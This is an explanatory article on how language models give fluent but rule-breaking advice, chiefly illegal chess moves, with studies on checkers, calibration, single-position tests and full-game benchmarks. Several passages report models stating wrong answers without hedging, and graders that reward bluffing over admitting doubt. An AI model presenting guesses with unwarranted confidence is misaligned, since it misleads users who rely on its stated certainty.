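# Confident advice from language models that breaks checkable rules: chess, games, mathematics and code

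## What a checkable rule is, and three ways advice can fail

People ask language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice on almost any subject, including which move to play in a game, why a program crashes and whether a proof holds. The answers tend to read as if someone who knows the field wrote them. In a few fields, a short computer program can determine whether an answer obeys the rules. Researchers have used these fields, especially chess, to measure how often fluent advice breaks the rules.

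### How a language model produces advice

A language model is a system trained to predict text. It answers a question by producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each according to how likely it is to follow everything before it. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns which continuations are common and which are rare in a huge body of text. During post-training, its developers push it towards answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, also token by token, before they answer. The amount of this reasoning is often adjustable through a setting called "reasoning effort".

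A language model can generate an answer without checking it against any rule. When someone asks for a chess move, the model produces text that its training makes likely, and unless a developer has attached a chess program, nothing checks whether the move is legal. The model may well have learned something that works like the rules, but its answer can sound the same whether or not it has.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical account of where plausible falsehoods come from. They compare writing an answer with a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid, and prove that a model's rate of false output is tied to its rate of misjudgement on the simpler task:

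err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is how often the same model misjudges whether an answer is valid, and V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous plausible strings. δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern links names to dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

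Chess is different because its rules form a pattern that fits on a few pages, so missing facts cannot explain an illegal move. A better parallel is another example from Kalai and colleagues, in which the model fits an existing pattern badly. When asked in 2025 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, though the correct answer is one.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better on average than one that admits doubt, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models to such tests reward bluffing. Human ratings may have the same effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the model learns their preference.

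The result is poor calibration, a mismatch between how confident answers are and how often they are right. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats it as a settled finding that models make assertive statements where the evidence calls for hedging or abstaining. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with the key reference removed, and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but wording was a weak guide to whether an answer was right, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely"; the rest of the unhedged ones were mostly plain statements. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings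 and were told to be concise, which may have reduced their hedging.

A user who learns how confident a model is when it says "likely" in one subject cannot safely assume that the word means the same in another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence from how rarely its repeated answers contradicted each other, then recorded the average confidence for each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, that average differed from the model's estimated confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller (0.08 and 0.12), but its phrases corresponded to such similar levels of confidence that they were little help in distinguishing more confident answers from less confident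 ones.

This matters because of overreliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that a confident tone increases trust even in wrong answers. Users therefore need a way to test the advice itself.

### What a checker can certify

A rule is checkable when a program, called a checker, can decide whether any given output obeys it. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, call the legality of a chess move a "fully specified, bounded procedure". The rules leave nothing to interpretation, the test always finishes, and the same rules hold in every position. Puzzles, code and formal mathematics also have checkers, but passing means something different in each.

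| Field | Checker | What a pass certifies | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules library | The move is legal in the position supplied | Whether the move is any good |
| Sudoku | Short script | Every row, column and box holds each digit once, and the given digits are unchanged | Whether the solver's explanation holds |
| Code | Compiler | The program is well formed and, in typed languages, its types fit together | Whether it does what the user wanted |
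| Code | Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | What it does on every other input |
| Mathematics | Proof checker such as Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what the English question meant |

A failed check also means something different in each field. When a chess library rejects a move, the move is illegal. When a proof checker rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, and the proof may only lack a step that a mathematician would fill in without noticing. A compiler can reject a sound program because the user's machine lacks a library the program needs. Chess gives the clearest result of the four fields, which is a good part of why it appeals to researchers.

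Even in chess, a rule check covers little more than the move itself. Under the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a position is illegal when no series of legal moves could have produced it. The widely used Python library python-chess applies a weaker test. According to its *Core* documentation, a position can pass the validity check without being reachable from the start of a game, so the library can check the legality of moves in a position that could never occur.

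### Forbidden advice: the pinned knight

Chess advice can fail in three ways: the move is illegal, the move is legal but bad, or the move is sound but the reasons given for it are false. One small position can show both the first and third failures.

White has a king on e1 and a knight on e2. Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e8. The rest of the board is empty, and it is White's turn. Moving the knight to c3 is illegal because the knight is the only piece between the rook and White's king, and FIDE's article 3.9.2 forbids any move that exposes one's own king to check. Players call such a piece pinned. Yet "Nc3 develops the knight" sounds like standard advice from a beginners' book.

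To put the question to a program, one needs notation. FEN is a one-line description of a position, and this one reads:

`4r1k1/8/8/8/8/8/4N3/4K3 w - - 0 1`

The line runs from the eighth rank down to the first, with digits for runs of empty squares, capitals for White's pieces and small letters for Black's. The "w" means that White is to move; the remaining fields record castling rights, a possible en passant capture and two move counters. SAN, the notation of chess books, writes the proposed move as Nc3, naming the piece and its destination. UCI, the notation that programs use to talk to chess engines, writes it as e2c3, naming the squares of departure and arrival. (The protocol's own text, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, has e7e8q for a pawn that promotes to a queen.)

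A checker then finds the fault in four steps.

1. It generates the knight's moves from geometry alone: c1, c3, d4, f4, g1 and g3. Programmers call these moves pseudo-legal, because they respect how the piece travels and what stands on the target square but ignore the safety of the king.
2. It plays Nc3 on its internal board.
3. It tests whether any black piece now attacks e1. The rook does, down the open file.
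4. It rejects the move and puts the knight back.

The other five knight moves are illegal for the same reason, since a knight always leaves its file when it moves. White has ten pseudo-legal moves here, six with the knight and four with the king, and only the king moves are legal. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Pseudo-Legal Move* page lists pins and a king already in check as the usual reasons a pseudo-legal move is illegal. According to the wiki, some early chess programs detected an illegal move only when the reply captured the king.

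Under FIDE's laws, the rook would still give check even if it were pinned and could not leave the eighth rank without exposing Black's own king. Someone who remembered the rule only vaguely would miss this. The checker needs no special case for it, because it tests only what the rook attacks.

Pins also affect how moves are written. *PGN-Standard.txt*, the text that defines the common file format for chess games, gives an example in which two white knights attack e2. A player would normally have to specify which knight moves there, but if one of them is pinned, "Ne2" is enough because only the other can legally move. A program therefore has to work out which moves are legal before it can read a move in SAN.

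That gives some importance to the harness, the software around a model in a test. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has, how its answers are read and how many retries it gets. The python-chess library distinguishes between text that isn't a move, a move that the rules forbid, and a move that could refer to more than one piece. Pleiss and colleagues counted unreadable answers as illegal moves. This hardly mattered for most of their models, which gave unreadable answers less than 1% of the time, but the share for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.4%. An illegal-move rate can therefore include unreadable answers, so it is worth checking how the harness read the answers behind any such rate.

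### Bad advice, and what an engine adds

After 1.f3 e5, White can legally play 2.g4, so a rules library accepts the move, but Black replies 2...Qh4 with checkmate. Catching advice to play such a move takes a chess engine, a program that searches for strong moves.

An engine generates legal moves as a checker does, then looks ahead. To choose a move for White, it tries White's moves, Black's replies and so on, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves White best off against Black's best defence. Stockfish, a leading engine, reports the score in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An advantage of 1.0 now stands for a 50% chance of winning rather than the value of one pawn, based on a model fitted to games Stockfish played against itself.

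Researchers use such scores to compute centipawn loss, the amount by which a move worsens the position. Pleiss and colleagues subtract the score after the move from the score before it, treat negative results as zero and cap the loss at 1,000. As a rough guide, they treat a loss under 10 as equal to the engine's own choice, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake, and far above 100 as a blunder. They give an illegal move the full 1,000, the same as a move that allows checkmate, because they count it as an immediate loss of the game. Under FIDE's laws, a first illegal move only gives the opponent two extra minutes, and a second one normally forfeits the game. The 1,000 is a convention, and an average that includes it mixes broken rules with weak play, so Pleiss and colleagues also report move quality without the illegal moves.

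The rules library determines exactly whether a move is legal, while the engine estimates how good it is. To search deeply, Stockfish discards more than nine moves in ten, so it can overlook some short checkmates that an exhaustive search would find. It may also crash on an illegal position, because its programmers assume that other software has already checked the input.

A model can do well on the rules of chess and still judge positions badly. Lichess' *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a blog post that reviews recent studies, reports that GPT-5 with its reasoning switched on scored 97% on tasks about the rules, such as naming a legal move or spotting a check, but only about 40% when it had to pick the right evaluation of a position from five options.

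### Sound advice with false reasons

In the pinned knight example, Kf2 is good advice because the king leaves the rook's file, which frees the knight, and still protects it. But if the adviser adds that White must play Kf2 "because the rook is giving check", the explanation is false, since the knight blocks the rook. Following the advice does no harm in this game, but a player who believes the explanation will take a false idea about check into later games.

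Neither the rules library nor the engine's score will catch a false comment about a move, because both check only the move itself. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) splits commentary into single claims and checks each with a suitable tool. One example is a comment that the queen move Qe4 centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. A query for the queen's location confirms the first claim. The second is false because b4 is not on the list of squares the queen attacks from e4, and the third is false because a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

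The method works only for claims that a program can check, such as those about piece locations, attacks, legal moves and material balance. It can't check claims about plans or how well the pieces work together, and Hebbar and colleagues leave purely strategic claims out of their measure of factual accuracy. Engines can't check these explanations either, because they score moves without explaining them. Of the three failures, false reasons are therefore the one that checkers cover least well, and where fluent writing can most easily mislead readers.

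### Why researchers study advice where a checker exists

For the first failure, at least, the error is certain, because the legality of a move like Nc3 is not a matter of opinion. The error is also easy to detect: Pleiss and colleagues could test multiple models on 1,500 positions and use a free library to check legality. And because the rules are the same in every position, harder rules cannot explain why a model obeys them in familiar positions but breaks them in strange ones, as happened in their tests.

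Checking advice against such a rule also doesn't require an expert judge, or a language model standing in for one. Hebbar and colleagues show a piece of chess commentary that an automatic grader built on a language model scored 4.9 out of 5, even though two of its three main claims were false. A well-written answer can also contain a mistaken dosage or a misread statute, but finding the error means paying a pharmacist or a lawyer, and another expert may disagree with them.

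## Tests on single chess positions: legality falls as positions become unfamiliar

The simplest way to test whether a language model follows the rules of chess is to show it one position and ask for one move. A line of FEN, the standard text notation for chess positions, gives the whole position, so the model doesn't have to remember earlier moves and errors can't build up as they do over a full game. A rules library then checks whether the move is legal.

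Pleiss and colleagues used this format to test whether models play more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. A model that has learned the rules might play worse moves on a strange board, but they should still be legal. A model that has mostly learned which moves tend to go with which kinds of position should break the rules more often as the boards get stranger.

### Three groups of positions

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so nobody outside these companies can look up which positions their models were trained on. Pleiss and colleagues estimated familiarity from the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games since 1952 by players rated 2,200 or higher. They built three groups of 500 positions each.

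To find the master-game positions, a program followed the moves in the database from the start of the game. It kept every position that had occurred at least 1,000 times and abandoned a line once the count fell below that. All 500 positions are therefore from well-known openings.

For the random-move positions, the program played ten random legal moves for each side and threw away any resulting position that appeared in the database of master games. The remaining positions have nearly all their pieces, and their pawns still look roughly like those of an opening.

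For the random-placement positions, the program put the two kings on random squares and then added up to ten pieces per side on random empty squares. It drew pawns at half their usual weight and allowed each side at most eight pawns and one queen. It rejected boards where the game was already over or where the side not to move was in check. The limit of ten pieces came from a trial with 50 simulated games, in which positions missing from the database had about 20 pieces on average.

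Each model received the FEN line and had to return its best move in both SAN and UCI, with a justification of at most three sentences. The prompt forbade tool use and warned that an illegal move would count as a failed attempt.

### How often the moves were illegal

Across all 1,500 positions, GPT-3.5 gave illegal SAN moves in 74.7% of its answers, GPT-4o in 41.5% and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort in 33.8%. The table breaks the results down by group, using UCI moves for the GPT models and SAN moves for Gemini and Claude.

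| Model and setting | Master-game positions | Random-move positions | Random-placement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

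Newer GPT models broke the rules less often, but most of the improvement was in familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, the rate of illegal moves fell by about four-fifths in positions from master games but barely changed on boards with randomly placed pieces.

Some of the errors are crude. In the Ruy López, one of the best-known openings in chess, GPT-3.5 suggested moving Black's queen to c8, where Black's own bishop stands. In one random-placement position, White is in check and must get out of it. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured with a knight, but both moves left the king in check.

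The quality of the legal moves fell too. In master-game positions, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost about 26 centipawns per legal move, roughly a quarter of what a program picking legal moves at random would lose. On boards with randomly placed pieces, none of the GPT models at their lowest settings beat the random program. Some of this drop may be because good moves are harder to find on those boards, which is why Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves.

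GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more. At moderate effort it made none in the master-game and random-move positions, and its illegal-move rate on random-placement boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. It used about 3,400 tokens per master-game position and about 17,000 per random-placement position, which Pleiss and colleagues equate to about 50 pages of text. Its legal moves on random-placement boards still lost 186 centipawns on average, compared with 9 in the openings.

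Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge, because it reduced centipawn loss by a smaller proportion on random-placement boards than on other boards. The legality results fit that conclusion less well. Reasoning removed about four-fifths of the illegal moves on boards that GPT-5 had almost certainly never seen, which is hard to explain by better recall.

The headline rates therefore describe models answering with little or no reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026. Nobody seems to have published the same test on commercial models from late 2026, so the table is a poor guide to how often current models break the rules.

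### Other explanations for the rise

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues infer that a model that breaks them more often in unfamiliar positions isn't applying them as general rules. This is a good argument, but the three groups of positions differ in more than familiarity.

Claude gave 216 unreadable answers, which count as illegal. The main cause was a limit of 1,024 output tokens. Anthropic's interface requires users to set a limit, and the other tests did not have one. Claude hit the limit 201 times, 200 of them on random-placement boards, each time because it had started reasoning in ordinary prose when the prompt asked only for a short structured answer.

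Claude's 72.0% illegal-move rate on random-placement boards includes answers that were cut off before giving a move. Excluding them lowers the rate to 54.3%, but that figure could also be biased if Claude wrote its longest answers on the hardest boards. Even if every cut-off answer would have ended in a legal move, the rate would be about 33%, twice the 17% in random-move positions, so cut-off answers don't explain all of the rise.

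Notation could also matter, because the software rejects ambiguous SAN moves, and UCI moves can't be ambiguous. When Pleiss and colleagues rescored the GPT models on their UCI moves, the overall rates changed by four to six points. GPT-3.5 did worse, at about 80%, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal effort did better, at about 37% and 30%. Every GPT model still had its highest rate on random-placement boards. The rescoring didn't cover Gemini or Claude, but only 0.47% of Gemini's answers were unreadable, so bad notation can explain little of its 51.6% rate.

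Check is a more serious problem for the argument. The side to move is in check in 54% of the random-placement positions, compared with 3.4% of the random-move positions and 0.4% of the master-game positions. This is a side effect of the method, which kept one king out of check and left the other to chance. The same rules apply everywhere, but the openings hardly test the rules on check. A model that knew how every piece moves but ignored check would therefore do very well in the openings and badly on the random-placement positions.

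Depending on the model, positions in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random-placement boards, but they don't explain the whole rise. In positions without check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% after random placement, and the other models' rates also rose. GPT-5 at moderate effort, though, made nearly all its illegal random-placement moves when in check. It gave illegal moves in 21.9% of the 270 positions in check (about 59) and 0.9% of the other 230 (about 2).

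Pleiss and colleagues also had no human players to compare with. They cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan, in which novices and experts made errors less than 1% of the time on a check-detection task, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols. That supports the idea that people become slower without breaking more rules, but spotting a check is easier than choosing a legal reply to one. The participants also didn't have to picture the board from a line of FEN, which many players would find hard.

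The FEN of a common opening may split into familiar tokens, while that of a random board may split into unusual ones that are harder for a model to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues did not test other ways of describing the board, so some of the illegal moves may come from misreading the position rather than misapplying a rule.

### Models whose training data is known

Experiments on small chess models have given mixed results. Researchers train these models themselves, so they can control the training data, which outsiders can't do for GPT-5 or Claude.

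Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a model can obey the rules in positions far outside its training data. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on about 528 million positions from Lichess games, each labelled with Stockfish's top move. Before training, they removed every position that requires a pawn promotion, such as one where White has three queens or one where a side has two bishops on the same colour of square.

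All of the network's moves were legal on ordinary positions. The share of legal moves was 97.2% on boards with extra pieces, 97.6% on boards with same-coloured bishops, and about 97% on starting positions with the back row shuffled. The strangest set of positions gave White two to four rooks and up to 15 knights. In that set, only 2% of the network's moves matched Stockfish's first choice, but 90.2% were legal, so the network still mostly followed the rules when its play had become very poor.

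This is good evidence that such networks can do more than repeat moves from positions they have seen. But the shuffled starting positions contain no checks, and in the set with many knights Black has only a king, so White can't be in check or have a pinned piece. These sets therefore don't test the rule that caused most of the commercial models' errors.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested that rule directly. They trained small language models on chess games that included replies to check, but never trained the models to predict those replies. They then measured the probability that a model with 64 million parameters gave to each possible move in 8,313 new positions with the king in check.

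The model put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for an identical model with the full training signal. Training on the rest of chess had taught the first model how the pieces move, but only part of what check requires. It chose among legal replies nearly as well as the fully trained model. When there were several, its favourite legal reply was the move from the actual game 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

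A little training on one kind of check did not help a model with another kind. Marosi and Antal took a smaller model that had been trained on games without any checks and trained it on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks. A player can't block a knight's check, and must move the king or capture the knight. The total probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of the same kind, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where the only legal replies were blocks. The model seems to have learned several separate habits for getting out of check instead of one general rule.

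Commercial models were trained on many texts that discuss checks, so the experiment doesn't reproduce their situation. But it makes it more plausible that a model could handle common kinds of check and still fail when the check, or the way out of it, looks unusual.

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained versions of a 25-million-parameter model on pairs of positions and best moves, then tested them on puzzles with a forced checkmate. The version trained on puzzles gave legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the version trained on games between copies of Stockfish. Tang attributes the gap to the kind of positions each version had seen. But the puzzle version had trained on 13.3 million positions and the other on fewer than 55,000, so the amount of data could explain much of the gap.

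Tang's results also show that the wording of a question can greatly affect how often a model gives a legal move. One test added a line stating how many moves away checkmate was, which had no bearing on which moves were legal. The line raised OpenLLaMA 3B's share of legal answers from 5.5% to 20.0% and lowered RedPajama 3B's from 19.3% to 3.1%. Both are weak base models with no special chess training.

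### Questions about the rules themselves

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests 15 models with questions about the rules instead of having them play. It has 1,100 questions, 100 in each of 11 tasks. In some tasks, the model must identify where every piece stands, which piece is giving check, or which squares a piece can capture on, move to or protect. In others, it must list all the legal moves in a position, all those of one piece, or all those that give check. In the last three, it is given a position and up to 15 moves and must write the exact FEN that results.

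A model that lists 30 legal moves correctly but leaves out one gets no credit, so these tasks are harder in one way than naming a single legal move. GPT-5's score of 97% with reasoning switched on, mentioned in the previous section, is therefore more impressive than it may sound. Wen and colleagues took their positions from Lichess puzzles and broadcast games, so the score agrees with Pleiss and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 at moderate effort made illegal moves only on random-placement boards.

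Reasoning again raised scores across the whole of ChessQA, which also covers tactics, evaluation and commentary. GPT-5 rose from 44.0% to 79.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 41.7% to 51.8%. The average gain for models tested with and without reasoning was 14.7 points.

The remaining errors suggest that misreading the board is a common cause. In one question about tactics, a white knight stands on g6, but GPT-5 placed it on f6, one file to the left. It then explained how Black's queen attacks the knight and a pawn behind it, which would have been correct on the board it described. When Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%, although the FEN line already contained that information. Some apparent ignorance of the rules may therefore be trouble reading the notation,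 at least in weaker models, though most of their errors remained even with the list.

Some test positions are illegal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which models had to estimate an engine's score for a position with a white pawn on g1. White's pawns start on the second rank and only move forwards, so the position is impossible. DeepSeek Chat gave White a 100% chance of winning and left the error field empty. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also returned scores, ranging from level to more than nine pawns in White's favour. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position, correctly citing the pawn.

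The models were prompted to estimate scores as an engine would, and Stockfish returned a score of about five pawns for the same board. But Stockfish's users know it is designed for valid positions. Someone who mistypes a FEN line and asks a chatbot about it may reasonably expect the chatbot to flag the error.

### Puzzles that score only the best move

Some chess tests don't score legality. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) counts how often a model finds the right move. An illegal move and a legal but inferior one both score zero, so readers can't tell from a low score which is more common.

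Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, generated its 100 puzzles by computer so that models couldn't have seen them. Each game began with six random moves per side. Stockfish then played on at a randomly chosen strength, and a full-strength version searched the finished game for positions where the player had missed the only good move. A filter removed positions where that move was an obvious capture. The models receive each position in FEN and may write up to a million tokens before they answer.

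When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. The positions resemble those in the random-move group of Pleiss and colleagues, where GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves, so the best models probably failed far more often by choosing bad moves than illegal ones. The score is a year old and may not reflect how well today's models perform.

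People find the puzzles hard too. Epoch AI gave five players 20 puzzles each. Two players, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. The players' puzzles happened to be harder than the full set. The models scored 5.4 points lower on them on average, so comparing the players' results with the models' overall scores slightly favors the models.

In October 2026 the auditing organisation Generality Labs reviewed the test and gave it a "Verified" verdict, but found that several versions of Claude had often used up their token budget without submitting a move. The auditors wanted Epoch AI to report such cases separately from wrong answers. Claude had also run out of tokens before giving a move in the study by Pleiss and colleagues, which counted the unfinished answers as illegal moves. The auditors also found that the language model used to extract moves had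 misread a negligible number of answers, and that token budgets had varied between runs recorded under the same version number.

Epoch AI released a second version that month and reran every model it could. Models now submit their move through a tool, which compares it directly with the answer key. If a long answer breaks off, the software asks the model to continue, and if the whole budget runs out, it asks for an immediate move. Scores were broadly similar to before, so the faults had probably not distorted the overall results much. Epoch AI had kept too few records to establish which version of Stockfish produced the answer key.

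## Full games without help: how often models break the rules and when

In a full game, a model has to find a legal move dozens of times in a row, so even a low error rate per move can lead to an illegal move in many games. A few weak moves of its own can also leave its king in check with very few legal replies. When Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort, it made nearly all its illegal moves in such positions.

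### How Kaggle Game Arena runs a game

Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, runs Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the chess harness and report results for 11 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek offered in February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games, with each model playing White in half.

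1. The harness sends the model the position in FEN, the full list of moves so far and the colour it is playing. The prompt asks for the strongest move, states that the move must be legal and tells the model to reason step by step.
2. The model answers with one move in SAN.
3. The harness repairs small faults of notation, such as a missing symbol for check, and tests whether the move is legal.
4. If the move is legal, the harness plays it. If not, the harness adds a single line that calls the move illegal and asks for another.
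5. A model that fails four times on the same turn loses the game.

The models have no tools and no list of legal moves, and they get no explanation when a move is illegal. In one sample prompt, Black has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5, and White has only a king on h3. Black can give checkmate by moving the rook to h5. If the model instead answers Kg3, which would put the two kings side by side, it is told only that the move is not legal and has to work out whether it misread the board or forgot a rule.

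The designers added the move list because some earlier models read FEN poorly but could follow a game from its moves. Every prompt also contains the correct position, so simple forgetting does not explain an illegal move.

### The exhibition of August 2025

The four-attempt rule was first used publicly in August 2025, when eight models played a three-day knockout tournament. Expectations were low, and the Chess.com announcement, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on how models were then doing at games: "not very well atm!"

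Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its games to OpenAI's o3 within eight moves, each time because it failed four times in a row to find a legal move. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, writes that Kimi K2 followed opening theory for a few moves, but its play deteriorated once the game went beyond that theory. In its comments, the model sometimes misplaced the pieces and sometimes placed them all correctly but was wrong about how one of them moves.

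Of the four matches that day, only Gemini 2.5 Pro against Claude 4 Opus had more checkmates than forfeits. But most games in the whole event ended in checkmate, according to The Spectator's *llm chess*, so forfeits must have been rarer in the later rounds. o3 beat Grok 4 4–0 in the final (Chessdom, *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*).

A knockout with four games per match is a poor way to rank models, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presented the exhibition as a sample, with the real rankings to come from many games between every pair of models. The lineup also became outdated quickly. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Kelly (2026) in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

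### How many retries, and when

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues count every rejected answer as a retry. The table lists these counts with each model's Elo rating, which measures playing strength from game results. The ratings apply only within Game Arena, where the weakest model is rated zero, so they can't be used to predict how a model would do against people.

| Model | Retries per game | Game Arena Elo |
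|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | under 0.2 | 1325, 1297 |
| GPT-5.2 | usually well below 1 | 933 |
| o3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast | about 0.5 to 1.7 | 1009, 773, 632 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | over 5, often over 10 | 122, 0 |

(One caption labels the averages "per turn", but no turn allows more than three retries, so a count of ten can only refer to a game.)

If a model makes 40 moves in a game, 0.2 retries means about one failed attempt in 200, and ten retries means one in five, so reliability varies widely between models. Stronger models generally needed fewer retries, but o3 needed more than GPT-5.2 despite having a slightly higher rating.

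The counts include answers in the wrong format. This probably matters most for the models with the lowest counts, because a few such answers could make up a large share of their totals.

In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half, so the failure rate was roughly four to nine times as high in the second half. Formatting alone would not explain this timing. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute it partly to memorised openings and partly to positions growing more complex. One frequent fault they report is that a model in check proposes a move that leaves its king in check.

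The number of retries the same model needed also varied with its opponent's strength. A strong opponent gives more checks and leaves fewer good squares, so this fits the trouble models have with check. But it also makes the effect of being late in the game hard to separate from the effect of losing, because weaker models reach the second half in worse positions. Nobody has reported retry rates for equal and lost positions at the same move number.

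When free to choose, the models nearly always played the Sicilian Defence, so the organisers ran a variant of the test that started games from 20 popular openings, with each side's first move already made. The ranking hardly changed, and retries were still concentrated in the middlegame and endgame. The results therefore don't depend on the Sicilian, but they may still depend on opening theory in general, since all 20 openings must be very common in any collection of games. The tests on unfamiliar single positions address that possibility more directly.

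### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model's moves are legal 99% of the time and that each move is an independent draw. The chance that a game with 40 moves by the model contains no illegal move is

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

so about a third of such games contain at least one. At 99.9% the share falls to about 4%, and at 95% it rises to 87%. A legality rate that would look excellent in a test on single positions can still mean a broken rule every few games.

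The public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, by chessbenchllm, records how often models' moves are legal on the first attempt in games against chess programs and each other. These rates can be put into the formula. In mid-November 2026 the leaderboard included several recent models. The last column below is the formula's prediction, not an observed result.

| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Legal on first attempt | Predicted share of 40-move games with no illegal move |
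|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 13 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 118 | 99.6% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 61 | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 11 | 98.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 214 | 91.9% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 204 | 86.9% | under 1% |

The best current models have nearly stopped making illegal moves in ordinary games. Their ranking means little. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, played 11 games. At 40 moves a game, those would contain about eight illegal moves, and one or two bad games could account for most of them.

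GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's result is surprising because the model dates from 2023 and does no reasoning before it answers. The chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 47.8% over 299 games. Playing legally through a full game evidently depends on more than general ability.

In chessbenchllm, GPT-5 at minimal effort broke the rules on 8.1% of its first attempts. Pleiss and colleagues measured 3.0% in well-known openings and 21.0% after random moves. A rate between the two is about what one would expect, since full games start from familiar positions and then reach unfamiliar ones. The comparison is rough because chessbenchllm also shows the model a drawing of the board, the move history and its own earlier reasoning.

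The formula probably overestimates how many games contain an illegal move, because it assumes every move is equally likely to be illegal, while real illegal moves cluster in difficult games. In 100 games of 40 moves each, a 1% error rate produces 40 illegal moves. They would affect about 33 games if they were scattered at random, but only ten if each affected game had four.

### Why a retry is not a fresh attempt

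Retries appear to make forfeits rare. If 30% of a model's attempts were illegal and each attempt were independent, the chance of four failures in a row would be 0.3^4, or 0.0081 per move. Over 40 moves, the chance of at least one such run is

1 − (1 − 0.0081)^40 ≈ 0.28

so about 28% of games would end in a forfeit, even though nearly every game would contain many illegal attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because the position stays the same and whatever confused the model the first time is still there. The share of games forfeited is very sensitive to this. If each attempt after a first failure fails 60% of the time instead of 30%, the chance of a forfeit per move rises to 0.3 × 0.6^3, or about 0.065, and roughly 93% of games end in a forfeit.

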